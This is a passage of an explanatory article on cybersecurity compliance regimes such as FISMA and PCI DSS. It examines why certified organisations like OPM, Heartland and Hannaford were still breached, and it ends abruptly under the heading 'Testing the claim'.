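# Cybersecurity compliance regimes and whether they improve security

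## How security compliance regimes are meant to work

Governments, card companies and large customers require organisations to protect their computer systems to a stated standard and to prove it. A compliance regime is a set of such requirements, plus the checks and penalties that enforce them. In the United States the practice goes back to the Computer Security Act of 1987, which required federal agencies to protect sensitive systems and train their staff. The card industry followed in 2004 with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Visa led the programme at first, and a council of five card companies took it over in 2006.

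A compliance regime is meant to reduce intrusions, losses and outages. Inspectors, however, can mostly check only whether an organisation has particular safeguards, called controls, and records to show for them. An organisation can pass an inspection and still be breached within weeks. *Compliance Cautions*, a 2020 study of three US standards by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, recounts that auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013 and that a massive data breach followed in November. Whether such a case counts against the regime depends on where the process broke down, which is easiest to see by following a single requirement.

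### One requirement, from rule to penalty

Under requirement 8.4.2 of PCI DSS, a retailer that stores card numbers must make anyone who connects over a network to the systems that hold card data (the "cardholder data environment") log in with more than one kind of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone. This was a recommendation until 31 March 2025 and has been compulsory since.

To meet the requirement, the retailer installs a control, in this case a multi-factor login system, either at the entrance to the network or on individual applications. The system's settings and login records provide evidence of the control. An assessor, the person or firm that judges whether the retailer meets the requirements, then examines the settings and watches staff log in. The copy of the standard on the website WithPCI lists both tests next to the requirement. The revision history in the PCI Security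 Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025) shows that rules and assessment procedures have shared one document since October 2008.

Who assesses a merchant depends on how many card transactions it handles. Under Mastercard's *Site data protection merchant levels*, a merchant with more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year needs an annual assessment that ends in a formal Report on Compliance. A merchant with between one and six million completes an annual self-assessment questionnaire. A merchant that passes gets a document loosely called a certificate, which its bank and the card companies rely on until the next assessment. One assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies that fail are fined $5,000 to $100,000 a month until they fix the problem. If non-compliance leads to a breach, the company may also have to pay for its customers' credit monitoring or lose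 the right to process card payments.

A certificate covers less than its readers may assume. It applies only to the systems within the scope of the standard or assessment, and it describes the organisation only as it was on the days the assessor visited.

### The kinds of rule a regulator can write

A regulator who wants safer logins, or safer anything, has five broad options.

- A prescribed control names the safeguard: every remote login must use two factors.
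- A process requirement, also called a management-based duty, obliges the organisation to carry out or document an activity, whatever its effect: assess the risks to customer data every year and write a plan to reduce them.
- An outcome-based requirement states a condition to reach by any suitable means: no one can obtain administrator access with a password alone.
- A narrow mandate orders one specific, checkable thing by a date: install this update on every affected server within two weeks.
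- Liability after harm leaves the precautions open and attaches a cost to the result: a company that leaks its customers' bank details compensates them.

One regime can mix these approaches. For administrators' logins, the text on WithPCI prescribes multi-factor login but also sets an objective that an organisation may meet in its own way (a single factor must not be enough to get in). The labels also mean different things in different fields. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* puts "outcome-based regulation" in the same category as liability, whereas in cybersecurity the phrase usually refers to a state the organisation must be in, not to its breach rate.

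The National Academies observe that prescribed controls give clear instructions and make compliance easy to verify, but are far removed from the harm that motivated the rule and leave little room for better methods. Prescribed controls also go out of date. Stevens and colleagues found that the US tax authority's rules for protecting tax data still required passwords to expire periodically, which encourages people to write new passwords down near their desks. Liability addresses the harm directly, but firms may underestimate what they would have to pay, either because they do not expect an incident or because bankruptcy and insurance limit the amount.

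Process requirements make companies plan for safety instead of ordering them to be safe. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when this makes sense. It divides an organisation's work into planning, acting and producing outputs, and regulators can intervene at any of these stages. If regulators can measure outputs easily, they can set a target and let firms choose the method. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, regulators can prescribe the technology. Both approaches work poorly when outputs are hard to measure and firms differ widely, and there is then a good case for making firms analyse their own hazards and write their own plans. The paper's cases come from food safety, chemical accidents and toxic chemicals, but cybersecurity also fits these conditions well. A hospital and a power company run very different systems, attackers change their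 methods, and a year without a known intrusion may mean good defences, luck or an undetected intrusion.

The weakness of this approach is that a firm can write a plan and do nothing with it. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's incentives, assuming that it learns whether carrying out the plan would bring a net gain or loss only once it has planned. Without penalties, the firm plans only if it expects the gain to exceed the cost of planning, and acts only if carrying out the plan turns out to be worthwhile. If planning looks too expensive in advance but acting would in fact bring a net gain, the regulator needs only to penalize failure to plan, because the firm will choose to act once it has done the analysis. If acting would bring a net loss, the firm will act only if the expected penalty for planning and then not acting is larger than that loss. Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most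 commonly lack sufficient incentive either to plan or to act, so the regulator has to enforce both.

Forcing firms to act on what their planning reveals can discourage them from planning. Suppose planning has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a saving of $1 million. Its expected value is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that planning reveals a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to plan. Stevens and colleagues found a similar problem in PCI DSS version 3.2, which had two extra tests that assessors applied only to companies with certain optional security tools. A company could avoid the tests by not having the tools, though the researchers rated the risk from this as low.

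Such rules have had mixed results in practice. In 2000–01 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations of the planning rules at 44 of them, nearly always an incomplete hazard analysis. Yet in the department's samples, *Salmonella* levels were roughly 10 to 60 per cent lower than before the rules, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these comparisons do not control for other causes. The department could test the meat as well as review the paperwork, but a regulator who reads a company's cyber risk assessment has no equally simple test of the company's security.

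### The main regimes

Seven regimes recur in the debate. In the table, remediation means removing a vulnerability, usually by installing a software update. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of software flaws that attackers have already used.

| Regime | Who must comply | What it demands | Who checks | What failure costs |
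|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA (Federal Information Security Modernization Act) | US federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them | A security programme, with controls chosen according to risk | The agency's own assessors; its inspector general every year | Poor ratings reported to Congress; no fines |
| PCI DSS | Organisations that store, process or transmit card data | Hundreds of mostly prescribed controls | An outside assessor for the largest merchants; self-assessment for many others | Fines; loss of card processing |
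| CISA directives | US federal civilian agencies | Specific actions by a date, such as remediation of flaws in the KEV catalog | CISA, through agency reports and scans | Pressure from senior officials; no fines |
| UK Cyber Assessment Framework | Many operators of essential services; government departments | Outcomes, with indicators of good practice | Self-assessment, then a regulator or independent reviewer | For operators, enforcement notices and possible fines |
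| CMMC (Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification) | US defence contractors that handle non-public government information | From 15 basic controls to 110 and more, by level | Self-assessment at the lowest level; private or government assessors above it | No contract; legal liability for false claims |
| SOC 2 | Service companies whose customers ask for a report | Controls that the company designs to meet an accounting body's criteria | An accounting firm that the company pays | A critical report; lost customers |
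| Cyber Essentials | UK organisations that volunteer or bid for certain public contracts | Five groups of basic technical controls | Self-assessment that a certification body reviews; hands-on testing for the "Plus" version | No certificate; lost contracts |

### Five explanations for a breach at a certified organisation

When a certified organisation is breached, the standard may have lacked a control that would have stopped the attack. Stevens and colleagues looked for such gaps by reading three standards line by line: PCI DSS, the tax-data rules, and one of the security standards for the North American electric grid. They assumed that an organisation did everything in the text and nothing more. They found 148 weaknesses, 46 of them in PCI DSS, including sections that relied on antivirus software alone to keep out malware. Four compliance experts then reviewed 49 of the 148, a selection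 that favoured the most serious, and confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. Nobody traced a breach to these weaknesses, and the experts pointed out that organisations often have defences beyond the required minimum. If missing controls are the main problem, standards writers should add them and revise more quickly, or specify outcomes that do not go out of date.

Alternatively, the standard was adequate, but the assessor passed a control that was missing or did not work. Organisations can mislead assessors, and assessors can be rushed or lack expertise. Under PCI DSS, CMMC, SOC 2 and Cyber Essentials, an organisation that uses an outside assessor generally chooses and pays it, and Coglianese and Lazer expect private certifiers to be at least marginally more lenient than government inspectors to satisfy their clients. Reform would have to change who selects and pays assessors, or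 have a regulator repeat some of their work and punish bad assessments, because better controls would not fix this problem.

A third possibility is that the organisation complied on the day of the audit and then stopped. Stevens and colleagues report that companies commonly attend to compliance before an audit and neglect it until the next one. The assessor they interviewed said that organisations typically assign one or two full-time employees to repairs for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection, finishing just in time. The remedy is continuous monitoring or unannounced checks.

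The attacker may also have come in through a system that was out of scope. PCI DSS version 3.2 applied its safeguards only to the part of the network with card data, so a company could pass with no security anywhere else, and an intruder could break into an unprotected neighbouring system and move across from there. Stevens and colleagues rated this danger unlikely but severe, and were told that version 4 would extend the rules to the whole network. A boundary remains, at least for multi-factor login. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Why do Requirements 8.3.9 and 8.3.10.1 focus on passwords/passphrases* explains that systems outside the card-data environment do not need it unless a user's access to them can provide a way into that environment. If scope is the problem, regulators should draw the boundary around the routes an attacker could take, even though there will be more to inspect.

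A compliant company can also be breached with every required control in place, either because nobody acted on a control's warnings or because the attacker defeated it. *Compliant, Yet Breached* (Chandola, 2017) describes a company that kept its payment terminals behind locks and cameras, as PCI DSS required. The locks opened easily and the cameras recorded nothing in the dark, because the finance department had refused to pay for better ones. This is box-ticking, which means meeting the letter of a requirement in a way that adds little or no security. Chandola, a security consultant, does not name the company, and the story does not show how common the problem is. The remedy for weak controls and ignored alarms is to test them with simulated attacks and to assign enough staff to respond. If a capable attacker defeats sound controls, the regime may not need reform, since even a standard that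 halved the number of breaches would leave some certified companies breached.

### Five positions and four questions of fact

People who disagree about what security rules should require tend to favour different explanations from this set. Their views fall into five positions, each best represented by a regime or legal approach.

- Critics of FISMA argue that process requirements have turned into paperwork, and that rules should demand measurement of how systems actually stand.
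- Defenders of PCI DSS argue that a detailed list of controls works, and that the firms that suffered breaches had stopped following it.
- Supporters of CISA's directives want a few narrow mandates with deadlines.
- Supporters of the UK Cyber Assessment Framework want regulators to state outcomes and have skilled people judge whether an organisation has reached them.
- Advocates of liability and disclosure would let organisations choose their own safeguards, make them report breaches, and charge them for the harm.

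Much of this dispute depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether anyone can measure security outcomes well enough to base rules on them. This matters most for liability, because a court cannot hold a firm liable for a breach that no one has discovered. The second is whether compliant organisations suffer fewer breaches. A simple comparison can mislead because of a selection effect: careful firms may be the ones that apply for certification, and they might have had fewer breaches without it. The third is whether assessments detect false compliance, since every regime that relies on certificates depends on this. The fourth is whether compliance work displaces security work, with teams collecting evidence when they would otherwise be fixing security problems. FISMA's critics think it does, and the same worry is a reason to keep a list of mandates short.

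## FISMA and the case that compliance became paperwork

The complaint that compliance rewards paperwork developed in response to the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA). Congress replaced that law in 2014 with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which has the same initials and imposes many of the same duties.

Nearly everything in the 2002 act was a process requirement. Every agency had to assess its risks periodically, write policies and plans to match, train its staff, keep an inventory of its major systems, test the controls on each one at least once a year, track the repair of weaknesses, and prepare for intrusions and outages. The agency's inspector general (its independent watchdog) or an outside auditor evaluated its security programme every year, and the agency reported to Congress and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

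### How an agency authorised a system

Since the mid-1980s, OMB had required an official to vouch for the security of each federal system. By 2002 this had become a two-part procedure. Certification was a technical evaluation of the system's controls, and accreditation was a manager's written decision to let the system run and accept the remaining risk. FISMA did not require either, but OMB used the number of accredited systems as a key measure of how well agencies carried out the act.

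The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the procedure in *Information Security* (2004). Under guidance that NIST, the federal standards body, issued in May 2004, the procedure worked roughly as follows.

1. The agency rates the harm that a breach of the system could do as low, moderate or high.
2. The system's owner selects controls to suit that rating and sets them out in a security plan.
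3. An evaluator tests the controls and writes an assessment report. Self-assessment is enough for a low-impact system, but higher ratings call for an independent evaluator.
4. The owner adds a list of weaknesses with dates for fixing them, called a plan of action and milestones, and sends the three documents to the authorising official. This is a manager with general responsibility for the work that the system supports, and not a member of the security staff.
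5. The official authorises the system, authorises it temporarily on stated conditions, or refuses.
6. The agency monitors the system, and repeats the whole exercise before any significant change and at least every three years.

Step 5 is a good idea because it makes a person with a budget sign for the risk. But the signature is only as reliable as the documents it is based on, and OMB gave agencies strong reasons to collect signatures quickly. It set a goal of 80 per cent of systems accredited by the end of 2003. It also rated agencies' management on a quarterly traffic-light scorecard. Washington Technology's *GAO* (2004) reported that an agency could not get a green e-government rating until it had accredited 90 per cent of its systems. Systems without accreditation could lose their funding.

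The average share of accredited systems rose from 48 per cent in fiscal 2002 to 62 per cent in fiscal 2003. Over the same period, the National Science Foundation went from 30 to 95 per cent, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) from zero to 91.

GAO then compared these claims with the files. All 24 major agencies told its auditors that accreditation required a current risk assessment. The auditors picked four agencies, mainly because they reported high rates, and read the files for 32 of their most critical systems. Only 23 had a current risk assessment, and 22 had results from control tests. Nineteen had a contingency plan, and the agencies had tested eight of those. For 15 systems, the file did not identify the risk that the manager was accepting. The sample was not random, but inspectors general had found similar gaps elsewhere.

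The totals were unreliable too. The Defense Department counted temporary authorisations as accreditations, while the National Science Foundation did not. Only 13 of the 24 agencies said in their 2003 reports that they had a complete inventory of their systems, so many did not know the total on which their percentage was based. In early 2004 the Departments of Agriculture and of Housing and Urban Development reported no accredited systems because their own officials doubted the quality of the work, although Housing and Urban Development had claimed 72 per cent two years before.

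### How Congress turned the reports into grades

Congress began grading agencies on computer security in 2000, when a House subcommittee chairman gave the government a D-minus based on self-reported answers, according to Government Executive's *Agencies get lackluster computer security grades* (2000). After 2002, the grades were based on FISMA reports. The House Government Reform Committee's *Sixth Report Card on Computer Security at Federal Departments and Agencies* (2006) includes the scoring sheet for fiscal 2005.

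| Area | Points | How an agency earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Annual testing | 20 | Reviewing a high share of its own systems and its contractors' |
| Plan of action and milestones | 15 | Recording, ranking and tracking known weaknesses |
| Certification and accreditation | 20 | Accrediting systems (12 points); testing controls (4); testing contingency plans (4) |
| Configuration management | 20 | Having an agency-wide policy on secure settings, less deductions |
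| Incident response | 15 | Following documented procedures for reporting incidents |
| Training | 10 | Training staff, with one point for reporting what the training cost |
| Inventory | 0 | No points to gain; 10 to lose for an incomplete or disputed inventory |

A total of 97 or more earned an A-plus, and 59 or less earned an F. No part of the score depended on how many intrusions the agency had suffered or what its tests had found. An agency that tested every system would have received the same score for testing whether the controls failed on all of them or worked on all of them. The committee gave 20 points for having a policy on secure settings, without first checking whether the settings were in use, and then deducted points if the policy reached too few of the relevant machines.

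The committee did give some weight to independent judgement. An agency lost half of its 12 points for accredited systems if its inspector general rated the accreditation process "poor", and all 12 if the rating was "failing". An agency that lost all 12 but earned full marks elsewhere would still have scored 88, a B-plus.

The scores also changed faster than agencies' defences usually do. Between 2004 and 2005 the Interior Department's score fell from 77 to 41.5 and OPM's rose from 72.5 to 98. A new scoring method for 2005 may explain part of this, but the Interior Department's security is unlikely to have halved in a year.

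### "You can cook the grades"

The best-known critics were Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security research and training organisation, and Bruce Brody, a former chief of cybersecurity at the Energy and Veterans Affairs departments. Both made their case in Government Executive's *FISMA Fizzles*. Paller complained that agencies hired contractors to accredit one system at a time, and that the contractors reused generic text from one report to the next. He argued that only the vulnerability testing was useful, and that it was a small part of what the contractors delivered.

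Brody objected to the incentives the grades created. "You can cook the grades," he said. An agency with a bad grade was criticized from all sides, so it spent money on documents until the grade improved, whether or not its security did. Because the grading went system by system, an agency that found a hole in one system patched that system and did not look for the same hole in others. Agencies that tried to fix their networks as a whole scored badly while they did it. Dan Matthews, a former chief information officer of the Transportation Department, said this had happened there. The department's scores only partly fit his account. They were low in 2001 and 2002, but by 2004 it had an A-minus.

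Brody said in Government Executive's *Focus on cybersecurity compliance called ineffective* that a low grade might be as misleading as a high one, since an agency could have good security but document it poorly. Nextgov's *Security experts fault FISMA paperwork* reported that he wanted OMB to give credit for continuous scanning and audit logs, which he thought could replace much of the accreditation paperwork.

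The claims about money are harder to support. Paller said that "we're blowing 90 percent of the money", at a time when the government spent $5.1 billion a year on cybersecurity. He gave no calculation. When GAO asked the 24 agencies what certification and accreditation had cost them in fiscal 2003, only 11 could answer, and their figures came to $75.5 million. Federal spending on IT security that year was $4.2 billion. Even if the other 13 agencies had spent ten times as much as these 11, accreditation would have taken about a fifth of the total. Paller may have meant 90 per cent of the accreditation money alone, which nobody had the data to check. Either way, the fact that most agencies did not know what the procedure cost them supports the critics more than the 90 per cent does. (Whether reporting drains security budgets in general is a separate question, and a later section takes it up.)

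FISMA had defenders. Tom Davis, the congressman who sponsored the act and whose committee issued the grades, called the view that it was a paperwork exercise "shortsighted", in Nextgov's *Anti-terrorism agencies get lowest grades* (2006). Scott Charbo, chief information officer at Homeland Security, which scored 33.5 for 2005, said that an agency in full compliance was a secure agency. More usefully, Gregory Wilshusen of GAO told Congress in 2009 that the measures had probably helped at first, when many agencies lacked basic controls, but that it was time to look at how well the controls worked, according to Nextgov's *Improved FISMA scores don't add up to better security, auditor says* (2009).

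GAO's file review supports much of what Paller and Brody said, since it found that agencies produced accreditations with little to back them up. The review does not show that the act caused poor security, because nobody knows how secure the same agencies would have been without it.

### The State Department's risk scores

The critics had a working example of what they wanted at the State Department, where John Streufert, the chief information security officer, ran a system called iPost that automatically scanned computers and gave each one a risk score. Streufert also knew the older compliance system well. The witness list in the House Government Reform Committee's *No Computer System Left Behind* (2005) shows that he was acting chief information officer at the US Agency for International Development in 2005. That agency scored 100 on the report card for the year, while State scored 37.5.

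GAO's *Information Security* (2011) explains how iPost worked. Scanning and management tools collected data on ten components, including known vulnerabilities, missing software updates, out-of-date antivirus files and old passwords. Each weakness added points to the computer's risk score. A missing critical update added 10 points, a missing medium one added 6, and a missing or unapproved version of a standard program added 5. The software added up the scores for each embassy or office, adjusted for size so that large and small sites could compete fairly, and converted the result into a letter grade from A to F. Administrators could see how their site ranked against others. If local staff had no power to fix a problem, its points went to the office that could fix it.

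Unlike a grade on the congressional report card, an iPost score could not be improved by writing a document. Administrators usually lowered it by installing the update, and the next scan confirmed the repair. Of 40 officials GAO surveyed, 31 looked at iPost at least once a week, and 32 found the numerical score for each vulnerability very or moderately helpful in deciding what to fix first. Only 22 found the ranking that helpful, and 7 did not find it helpful at all.

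Streufert reported that risk on the department's main unclassified network had fallen by about 90 per cent, and Route Fifty's *FISMA* repeated the figure. The SANS Institute gave the department an award for the programme in 2011 (*U.S. Department of State Office of the CIO Wins 2011 National Cybersecurity*, 2011), though the institute's research director had spent years arguing for this kind of approach.

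The 90 per cent fall was in State's own score, and GAO found large gaps in what that score covered. iPost scored only Windows computers. It left out the network's roughly 5,000 routers and switches, its firewalls, mainframes and databases, and also physical security, contingency plans and the vetting of staff. State had used standard severity ratings for vulnerabilities without adjusting them to its own circumstances, and officials acknowledged that they had not fully considered how likely an attack was or how much damage it would do. The score was therefore closer to a measure of poor maintenance than of risk, although attackers often get into poorly maintained computers.

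The scans also missed many computers. Every Windows computer should have had a weekly vulnerability scan. GAO checked 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010, and only 7 per cent of the scans had reached every Windows computer at the site. More than a quarter had reached fewer than 40 per cent. Reports also differed on how many computers State was monitoring, with totals from about 84,000 to 121,000.

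Missed scans could improve a badly neglected computer's vulnerability score. A computer that went 15 days without a vulnerability scan received 5 points, plus 1 for each further week, but its old results eventually dropped out of the database. State had guarded against this only for the separate management software on each machine, where the penalty for failing to report properly started at 100 points. GAO did not report that anyone had exploited the gap, and it concluded that iPost had improved security by giving staff timely information and a motive to act on it.

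State accepted some of the criticism but not the standard behind it. Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011) reports that the department's chief financial officer called securing every area GAO had listed "impossible and impracticable". That is a reasonable objection, since a partial measure that people act on can do more good than a complete one that they file away. But the 90 per cent fall in the score still does not establish that security improved, because nobody showed that intrusions fell with it.

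Streufert did not want to abolish FISMA either. Route Fifty reported that he called it "game changing" and said iPost had supplemented compliance rather than replaced it. The same article points out that State could hardly have scanned its systems without first knowing what they were, and that an inventory was one of FISMA's first requirements.

### The breach that the auditors saw coming

In 2015 OPM, which manages the federal workforce, disclosed that intruders had copied personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees and background-check records on 21.5 million people. The breach appears to be a clear example of what the critics describe, since OPM had scored 98 on the report card for 2005 and had claimed in early 2004 that 94 per cent of its systems were accredited.

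But those figures were about ten years old, and OPM was not passing its audits when the intruders arrived. Its inspector general had reported serious weaknesses in its security management since 2007. In the FISMA audit of November 2014, he found that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without valid authorisation. OPM had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, and none of its 47 major applications required staff to log in with their government smart cards. He recommended that the director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but OPM kept them running.

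The 2014 audit came too late, because the intruders had by then been in the network for months, but the earlier audits came in time. The process requirement had worked, since an independent assessor found serious problems and told the people in charge year after year. FISMA lacked any penalty that made ignoring the assessor worse for the agency than fixing the problems. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this outcome for an organisation that must plan but faces little penalty for failing to act. OMB could in principle withhold money from an insecure system, but switching off the computers that process federal pensions and security clearances would have hurt the public as well as the agency.

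The case still partly supports the critics. The intruders used login details stolen from a contractor. Compulsory smart cards might have kept them out, but an up-to-date authorisation letter would not have. The audit reported the lack of compulsory smart cards, its most important finding, in a long list that also included missing paperwork, and FISMA did not require OPM to fix it first.

### What changed after 2014

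Congress passed the new FISMA in December 2014, six months before the public learned of the OPM breach. The act dropped the requirement that inspectors general assess an agency's compliance, but still required them to assess whether its security was effective. Agencies had to tell Congress about major incidents within days, and OMB had to cut wasteful reporting from its rules. The act also wrote into law the Department of Homeland Security's power to issue binding orders to agencies.

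Scanning had by then spread beyond the State Department. In 2012 Homeland Security began the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which gives civilian agencies tools to find the devices on their networks and the flaws in them, and sends the results to agency and federal dashboards. The programme drew heavily on State's iPost system. According to GAO, Homeland Security had based its 2010 design for monitoring and risk scoring across government partly on iPost. OMB also let agencies with adequate monitoring replace the three-year accreditation cycle with continuing authorisation. Frequent scans address the weakness of a point-in-time assessment, but they would not have helped much at OPM in 2014, where managers already knew of problems and did not act on them.

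Inspectors general now grade agencies on a five-level maturity scale. The lowest level is "ad hoc", followed by "defined" (the agency has written policies), "consistently implemented", "managed and measurable" (the agency collects data on how well the policies work and uses them) and "optimized". An agency normally needs to reach the fourth level to count as effective. This improves on the 2005 scoring sheet because an agency that does not follow its written policy now sits near the bottom. In 2005 such an agency could keep 9 of the 20 points for secure settings even if it neglected the policy on all 11 kinds of product the committee listed. The scale still measures how an agency manages security rather than how often someone breaks into its systems.

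Recent results are poor. The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reported that the department's programme was "Not Effective" in fiscal 2025 for the sixth year running. The department reached "consistently implemented" on the core questions but only "ad hoc" on the supplemental ones. At the Small Business Administration, incident response reached the top level in fiscal 2025, but three of the other nine areas declined, according to SBA OIG's *Report 26-10* (2026). FedScoop reported that all nine were below the effective level and that the agency had policies it did not apply consistently.

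The latest audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs suggests that findings still carry few consequences. According to ExecutiveGov, only two of its 19 recommendations were new, some of the rest concerned repeat deficiencies, and the department did not concur with them. The auditors did close six older recommendations.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that inspectors general rated seven of 23 civilian agencies effective in fiscal 2020, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that they rated eight of 23 effective in fiscal 2022. The gain of one agency may mean nothing, because GAO also concluded in 2022 that the ratings needed to be more consistent and precise.

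GAO has doubted the measures for almost as long as it has doubted the agencies. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) found that agencies relied mainly on compliance measures, which were of limited use for judging effectiveness. GAO asked OMB in 2013 to add measures of effectiveness to the annual reports, and in 2017 it asked for a plan to evaluate the maturity model (*Federal Information Security*). In 2024 some agencies and inspectors general were still telling GAO that the metrics were not useful, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog recommends changes in FISMA metrics*. They wanted metrics tied to performance goals that also took some account of risk and staff shortages. GAO agreed, and recommended that OMB also develop metrics for the causes that inspectors general kept finding behind ineffective programmes, such as managers not being held accountable.

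## PCI DSS and the case that breached firms had stopped complying

PCI DSS has a penalty for failing, which FISMA lacked. It also specifies most of the controls a company must have, whereas FISMA mainly required agencies to write plans and run tests. Critics object that companies such as Target passed their assessments and then lost millions of card numbers. Defenders reply that breached companies had stopped complying by the time the thieves got in.

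### Who wrote the standard and who enforces it

Visa based the first version of PCI DSS on security programmes it already ran, according to the *2024 Payment Security Report* by Verizon, an American telecoms company that sells PCI DSS assessments. Finextra's *Visa pulls Heartland and RBS WorldPay from PCI DSS compliance list* names the five card companies behind the standard as American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa.

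The PCI Security Standards Council maintains the standard but has no part in enforcing it, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*. The card companies enforce it through contracts. In a February bulletin, Visa (2009) reminded its client banks that its operating regulations required them, their agents and their service providers to comply. Banks that handle card payments for shops then impose the standard on the shops. If thieves steal PINs from a shop that is found not to have complied, the shop's bank faces liability and possibly fines, according to a Visa notice. A lot of money can therefore depend on whether investigators decide that a breached company was compliant.

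The largest merchants, those with more than six million transactions a year, are known as Level 1, as Vijayan (2015) notes. The outside assessor who examines them each year is a Qualified Security Assessor, someone the council has approved for the work. Companies that process payments for others also need a yearly on-site assessment. Every quarter, an Approved Scanning Vendor from another council list probes a company's internet-facing systems for known flaws. (A later section looks at how well assessors and scanners do this.)

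The standard has twelve groups of requirements. Version 3.2.1, which companies used until March 2024, divided them into 252 control requirements with 440 test procedures, according to Verizon's *State of compliance*. The last column of the table, taken from Verizon's 2024 report, gives the share of companies that had every control in the group in place at an interim assessment in 2023, some months before the annual one.

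| Group | What the company must do | Fully in place, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control traffic into and within its network | 74.6% |
| 2 | Set up systems securely, without default passwords | 58.7% |
| 3 | Protect stored card data | 74.6% |
| 4 | Encrypt card data sent over open, public networks | 90.5% |
| 5 | Protect systems from malicious software | 79.4% |
| 6 | Develop and maintain secure software, including updates | 52.4% |
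| 7 | Limit access to people who need it for their work | 87.3% |
| 8 | Identify users and check their logins | 57.1% |
| 9 | Restrict physical access to card data | 85.7% |
| 10 | Log and monitor access | 60.3% |
| 11 | Test security regularly | 47.6% |
| 12 | Maintain security policies and programmes | 63.5% |

### The defenders' case

Most of this is ordinary good practice, and little of it is paperwork. Perhaps the most useful rule is in group 3. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) forbids merchants to keep a card's verification code, its PIN or the full contents of its magnetic stripe after the payment has gone through, even in encrypted form. A thief who later breaks into the merchant's database therefore cannot steal them. The standard also gives merchants a reason to keep card numbers in few places, because systems properly isolated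 from card data fall outside the assessment, which makes it cheaper.

Verizon points out that there was no worldwide standard for card data security before 2004. A list of basic controls is more useful to a shop with no security staff than an instruction to analyse its own risks.

The defenders' best-known claim comes from a security summit in March 2009, where Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said that nobody had yet found a breached company that was compliant at the time of the breach. According to Visa (2009), she added that yearly validation is only a minimum and that true compliance takes constant effort. Verizon later made a similar claim. Its investigators worked on nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) states that none of the companies was fully compliant when the breach happened.

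Verizon's interim assessments make it plausible that breached firms had stopped complying, because they show that companies often let controls lapse. Nearly all the companies in the data had passed an earlier assessment, but many did not have every control in place at the interim check. The share that did was 48.4 per cent in 2015, 55.4 per cent in 2016, 27.9 per cent in 2019, 43.4 per cent in 2020 and 14.3 per cent in 2023, according to the 2024 edition of Verizon's report.

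The fall to 14.3 per cent may exaggerate the decline. Verizon and five other assessment firms supplied the data, and Verizon does not claim that their clients represent all companies. The 2023 sample was also small. It covered 29,120 checks, or about 65 reports at the 2020 rate of 448 checks per report, and roughly nine of those reports showed full compliance. Verizon suspects that preparing for version 4.0 took up much of companies' attention that year. Companies were also close to full compliance on average, with only 4.5 per cent of controls missing.

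### Heartland and Hannaford

Heartland Payment Systems was the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States. A copy of Visa's list of compliant service providers, posted on the BreachExchange mailing list, shows that the assessment firm Trustwave validated Heartland as compliant on 30 April 2008. On 20 January 2009, Heartland announced a breach caused by malicious software in its processing system. Thieves stole more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and the supermarket chain Hannaford combined, according to a court document cited in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*. About 4.2 million of those numbers came from Hannaford, so nearly all of the total came from Heartland.

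Trustwave had also validated another processor, RBS WorldPay, on 31 July 2008. Intruders broke in that November and exposed the data of 1.5 million prepaid cardholders. Finextra reports that criminals are believed to have used the data to take about $9 million from cash machines.

Visa first sent banks a series of alerts about the cards exposed at Heartland. In March it removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay from its list of PCI DSS compliant service providers "based on compromise event findings", according to a Visa statement reproduced by the blogger Dissent (2009) in *Visa confirms RBS WorldPay also placed on probation*. Electronic Payments International reported that Heartland could keep processing Visa payments under strict conditions and would be on probation for two years after it requalified. Heartland passed a new assessment and was due back on the list on 4 May, less than two months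 after Visa's statement.

Some thought this was lenient. Digital Transactions quoted David Taylor, a security researcher, who said that probation "doesn't seem like it's tough at all". It also noted that Visa had refused to keep accepting transactions from the processor CardSystems after a breach in 2005. In January 2010, though, Heartland agreed to pay banks that had issued Visa cards up to $60 million for their losses (Visa, 2010).

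Hannaford is harder for the defenders to explain. It passed an assessment in February 2007, according to Supermarket News. The theft began on 7 December that year. AP's *Breach exposes millions of credit cards* (2008) reports that Hannaford passed its next assessment in February 2008, learned of the breach on 27 February and contained it on 10 March. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hannaford's breach is a warning for your PC* describes how the thieves' software had spread to about 300 servers and copied card numbers in transit from the checkout. Hannaford lost its certification immediately afterwards.

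Hannaford passed its assessment while the theft was going on, so a lapse between assessments cannot fully explain the breach. Either the assessor missed something, or a company could meet the standard with thieves' software on its servers. The second is quite possible. Group 4 requires encryption only on open, public networks, so a company may send card numbers unencrypted across its own network, and antivirus software can miss new malware. Hannaford's chief executive, Ronald Hodge, stressed that the company had been certified at the time of the breach, which is true under either explanation.

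### Testing the claim

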